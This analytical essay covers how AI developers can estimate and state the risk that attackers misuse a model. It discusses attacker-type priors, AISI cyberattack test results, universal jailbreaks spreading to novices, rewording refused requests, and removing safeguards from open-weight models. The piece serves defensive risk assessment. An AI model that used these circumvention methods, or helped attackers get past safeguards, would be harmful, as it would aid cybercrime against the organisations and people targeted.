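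The calculation includes a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and below 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It can be above 1 for open weights, since anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. By this calculation, for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, vetted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

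These figures depend heavily on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI. The 90 per cent range for that estimate is $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, public access would add about $13 billion, and vetted access would have to cut exposure to 7.5 per cent. At the high end, the figures are $133 billion and 0.75 per cent. So public access fails the $1 billion test across the whole range, while the verdict on vetted access depends on which figure is right. (The test itself is a bit unfair, as Anterola and colleagues admit, because the $1 billion comes from a Californian law about single incidents and they compare it with a year's total.)

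They tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support a numerical estimate. That result is useful because a formula will produce a number even from poor inputs.

Their evidence about capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used to test successive models. They propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards as soon as its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a standard confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to be above zero. This doesn't work, because the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For example, one completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25 per cent, which would trigger the rule.

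A model that can complete the attack may also fail every run by chance. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts. That success rate would matter a great deal if millions of people could use the model.

Even a precise success rate in a test isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) works through an example of estimating harm from jailbreaks and finds that the conditional probability needed for the estimate is unavailable. The values also depend heavily on who uses the system, so the calculation again depends on the prior over attacker types.

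### What a developer gains by stating the shares

Any decision to release a model depends on some view about who will use it, even if the developer leaves out the shares because they involve so many guesses. If the developer writes that view down, others can see that the result depends on experts making 0.1 per cent of attempts, and can ask why. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing uncertain figures because doing so lets specialists find the exact point at which they disagree.

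As with the patrols, rough estimates of each type's share of attempts can be enough to choose between safeguards. Suppose the developer in the three-type example can either halve the experts' success rate or stop novices completely. Halving the experts' rate lowers the failure probability by 0.00025 if experts make 0.1 per cent of attempts, and by 0.000025 if they make 0.01 per cent. Stopping novices lowers it by only about 0.00001 in either case. If the two measures cost the same, the developer should concentrate on experts as long as they make more than about 0.004 per cent of attempts.

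Priors also make it possible to set requirements that a useful system can meet. A rule that no type of attacker may succeed more than once in 1,000 attempts would prohibit the system in the example because of the experts, however rare they are. The same rule would probably prohibit most software, since a well-funded state can break into a lot of it.

Estimates can also improve over time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. They illustrate their approach with phishing, where attacks are common enough to provide regular evidence. It would help much less with pathogens, because there are few attacks to learn from.

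### When one attacker's method spreads

The formula gives each attacker type its own success rate, but attackers talk to each other. An expert may find a universal jailbreak, which works on any harmful request, and post it online, where novices can copy and paste it.

Suppose a published jailbreak raises the success rate of both novices and skilled attackers to 1 per cent. In the example, the failure probability rises about twentyfold, from about 0.0005 to 0.0105, although the mix of attackers hasn't changed. Novices now account for 94 per cent of failures, and the failure probability barely depends on whether experts make 0.1 or 0.01 per cent of attempts. The important unknown is now the chance that someone will publish the jailbreak.

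If the chance of a leak is 10 per cent a year, the average failure probability is about 0.0015. With 10,000 attempts a year, that average amounts to 15 successes, but the developer should expect about five in a year without a leak and 105 in a year with one. The developer could therefore learn little from a long run of years without a leak about how bad the next year could be.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps its red team working after release, lets it buy jailbreaks on black markets, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. They also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk takes about three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to finish their attempts, so the developer, which has promised to fix such problems within one month, can act in time. A one-month response would be too slow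 for an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats to future work.

### When novices become more capable

New models can have the same effect as a shared jailbreak. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later in 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill can no longer be inferred from the complexity of the attack. If they are right, a developer can't estimate how many expert attackers there are by counting sophisticated attacks.

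The AISI test shows how quickly the underlying capability has changed. Anterola and colleagues collected these results, for runs with the same computing budget.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

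In five months, the best result on the test rose from no complete attacks to six in ten, and the models did better with a larger computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. The test doesn't measure success against real companies, but someone who estimated a novice's success rate in November 2025 would have had good reason to revise it by May.

If an AI agent raises the novices' success rate in the example from 0.00001 to 0.001, the failure probability triples to 0.0015. The prior would still be correct as a count of people, but novices would be much more dangerous. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues studied, however, there was no consistent relationship between an attacker's skill level and how much AI helped him, so it isn't safe to assume that AI always helps the least skilled most.

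An attacker who can't get past a developer's safeguards can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it himself, where nobody can ban him. This makes the protected assistant look safer in a calculation like the one in the safety case, which measures only the harm the assistant adds. As open models improve, attackers can do more without the assistant, so it adds less harm even if total harm is rising, and its developer could meet the threshold without improving anything.

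### Can attackers see the safeguards?

The Stackelberg assumption that the attacker sees the plan is partly true for an AI assistant. The attacker finds out immediately whether the assistant refuses a request, and can keep rewording it until one version works, much as a terrorist group could send members through an airport to see who got searched. He may not know what triggers a ban or a report to the police, and every attempt to find out gives the developer evidence about him. If he has downloaded the model, he can study it for as long as he likes without anyone noticing.

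The order of moves is less clear than in the airport games. A developer who retrains the filters every day also moves after the attacker, so a method the attacker tested yesterday may fail today. This favours the defender, unless the attacker needs only one useful answer from the system.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that developers can keep attackers out by revealing as little as possible. In its model, hackers choose which computer system to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit them. The two groups are equally skilled, but bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw. Hackers can examine an open system without effort but must work to examine a closed one.

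Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a good hacker and 100 to a bad one, and examining the closed system costs 20. No good hacker will examine the closed system, so anyone who finds a flaw there will be a bad hacker. The full model is less extreme because rewards vary within each group. Still, Park and Park prove that whoever finds a flaw is more likely to be a bad hacker if the system is closed than if it is open. If there are enough hackers and their rewards meet some further conditions, the overall probability that a bad hacker finds the flaw first is also higher for a closed system.

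This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but it applies only partly to AI safeguards. Park and Park mention that AI companies have made similar arguments for keeping their models secret, but they don't test whether secrecy protects those models. Their argument also depends on owners fixing the flaws that good hackers report. A developer may block one jailbreak without blocking its variations, and can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In those cases, publishing the flaw could help attackers more than it helps the developer.

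A cautious bound on failure probability assumes that attackers know how the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues do this by giving the red team at least as much information as a novice would have. If a developer instead assumes that attackers know nothing about the safeguards, a single leaked document could make the bound wrong.

### Three ways to state the claim

A developer with the figures from the three-type example could report them in three ways.

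| Form of claim | What the developer would say | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One overall probability | At most 0.0006 of attempts succeed | Success rates and shares |
| A bound for each type | At most 0.00001 of novices' attempts, 0.001 of skilled attackers' and 0.5 of experts' succeed | Success rates |
| A bound over a set of priors | At most 0.0051 of attempts succeed if experts make between 0.01 and 1 per cent of them | Success rates and a range for the shares |

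The single probability is the easiest to compare with a threshold. It is also the easiest to misread as a measurement of the system alone, when it also depends on who tries to misuse the system. If experts make 0.2 per cent of attempts, the claim is false even though every red-team result was accurate.

With a separate bound for each attacker type, another team can test the claim about novices without knowing how many novices there are. Some AI companies already define their thresholds roughly this way. According to Jackson and colleagues, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks. Magic, another AI company, asks whether a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Neither company gives a number for the attacker's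 chance of success, so these thresholds are not yet bounds.

The smallest bounds take the most attempts to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that novices succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, a red team would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row. Testing the bound for skilled attackers would take about 3,000. Twenty attempts could show that experts succeed roughly half the time, but the developer would have to find testers as good as the real experts. Murray and colleagues think a realistic study of the most capable states is impossible.

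The developer can limit this problem by assuming that experts always succeed. In the example, this only doubles the overall failure probability, from about 0.0005 to 0.001, because the true success rate can't be more than twice the estimate of 0.5. The experts' estimated share of 0.1 per cent, however, could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no red team can correct it.

Separate bounds for each type of attacker let the developer avoid guessing how many attackers of each type there are, but the regulator still has to guess before deciding whether to allow the release. A success rate of 0.5 for experts might be acceptable if there are three of them in the world and disastrous if there are 3,000.

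The third form replaces that guess with a range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows this, since its definition lets a guarantee cover a set of world models. In the example, the failure probability rises from about 0.00007 to 0.005 as the experts' share rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent, with skilled attackers fixed at 1 per cent. The bound depends only on the top of the range, so critics can focus on whether experts could make more than 1 per cent of attempts. If the developer can't limit the experts' share, the bound rises to 0.5, the success rate of the most dangerous type.

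The second and third forms work well together, because a reader who rejects the range can apply a different one to the same success rates. Both still depend on who counts as a novice, which is a good reason to define attacker types by money and time instead of skill. A person with $30,000 and three months stays in the same category when a better model comes out or someone starts selling a jailbreak, and the developer can repeat the test with whatever that budget now buys.
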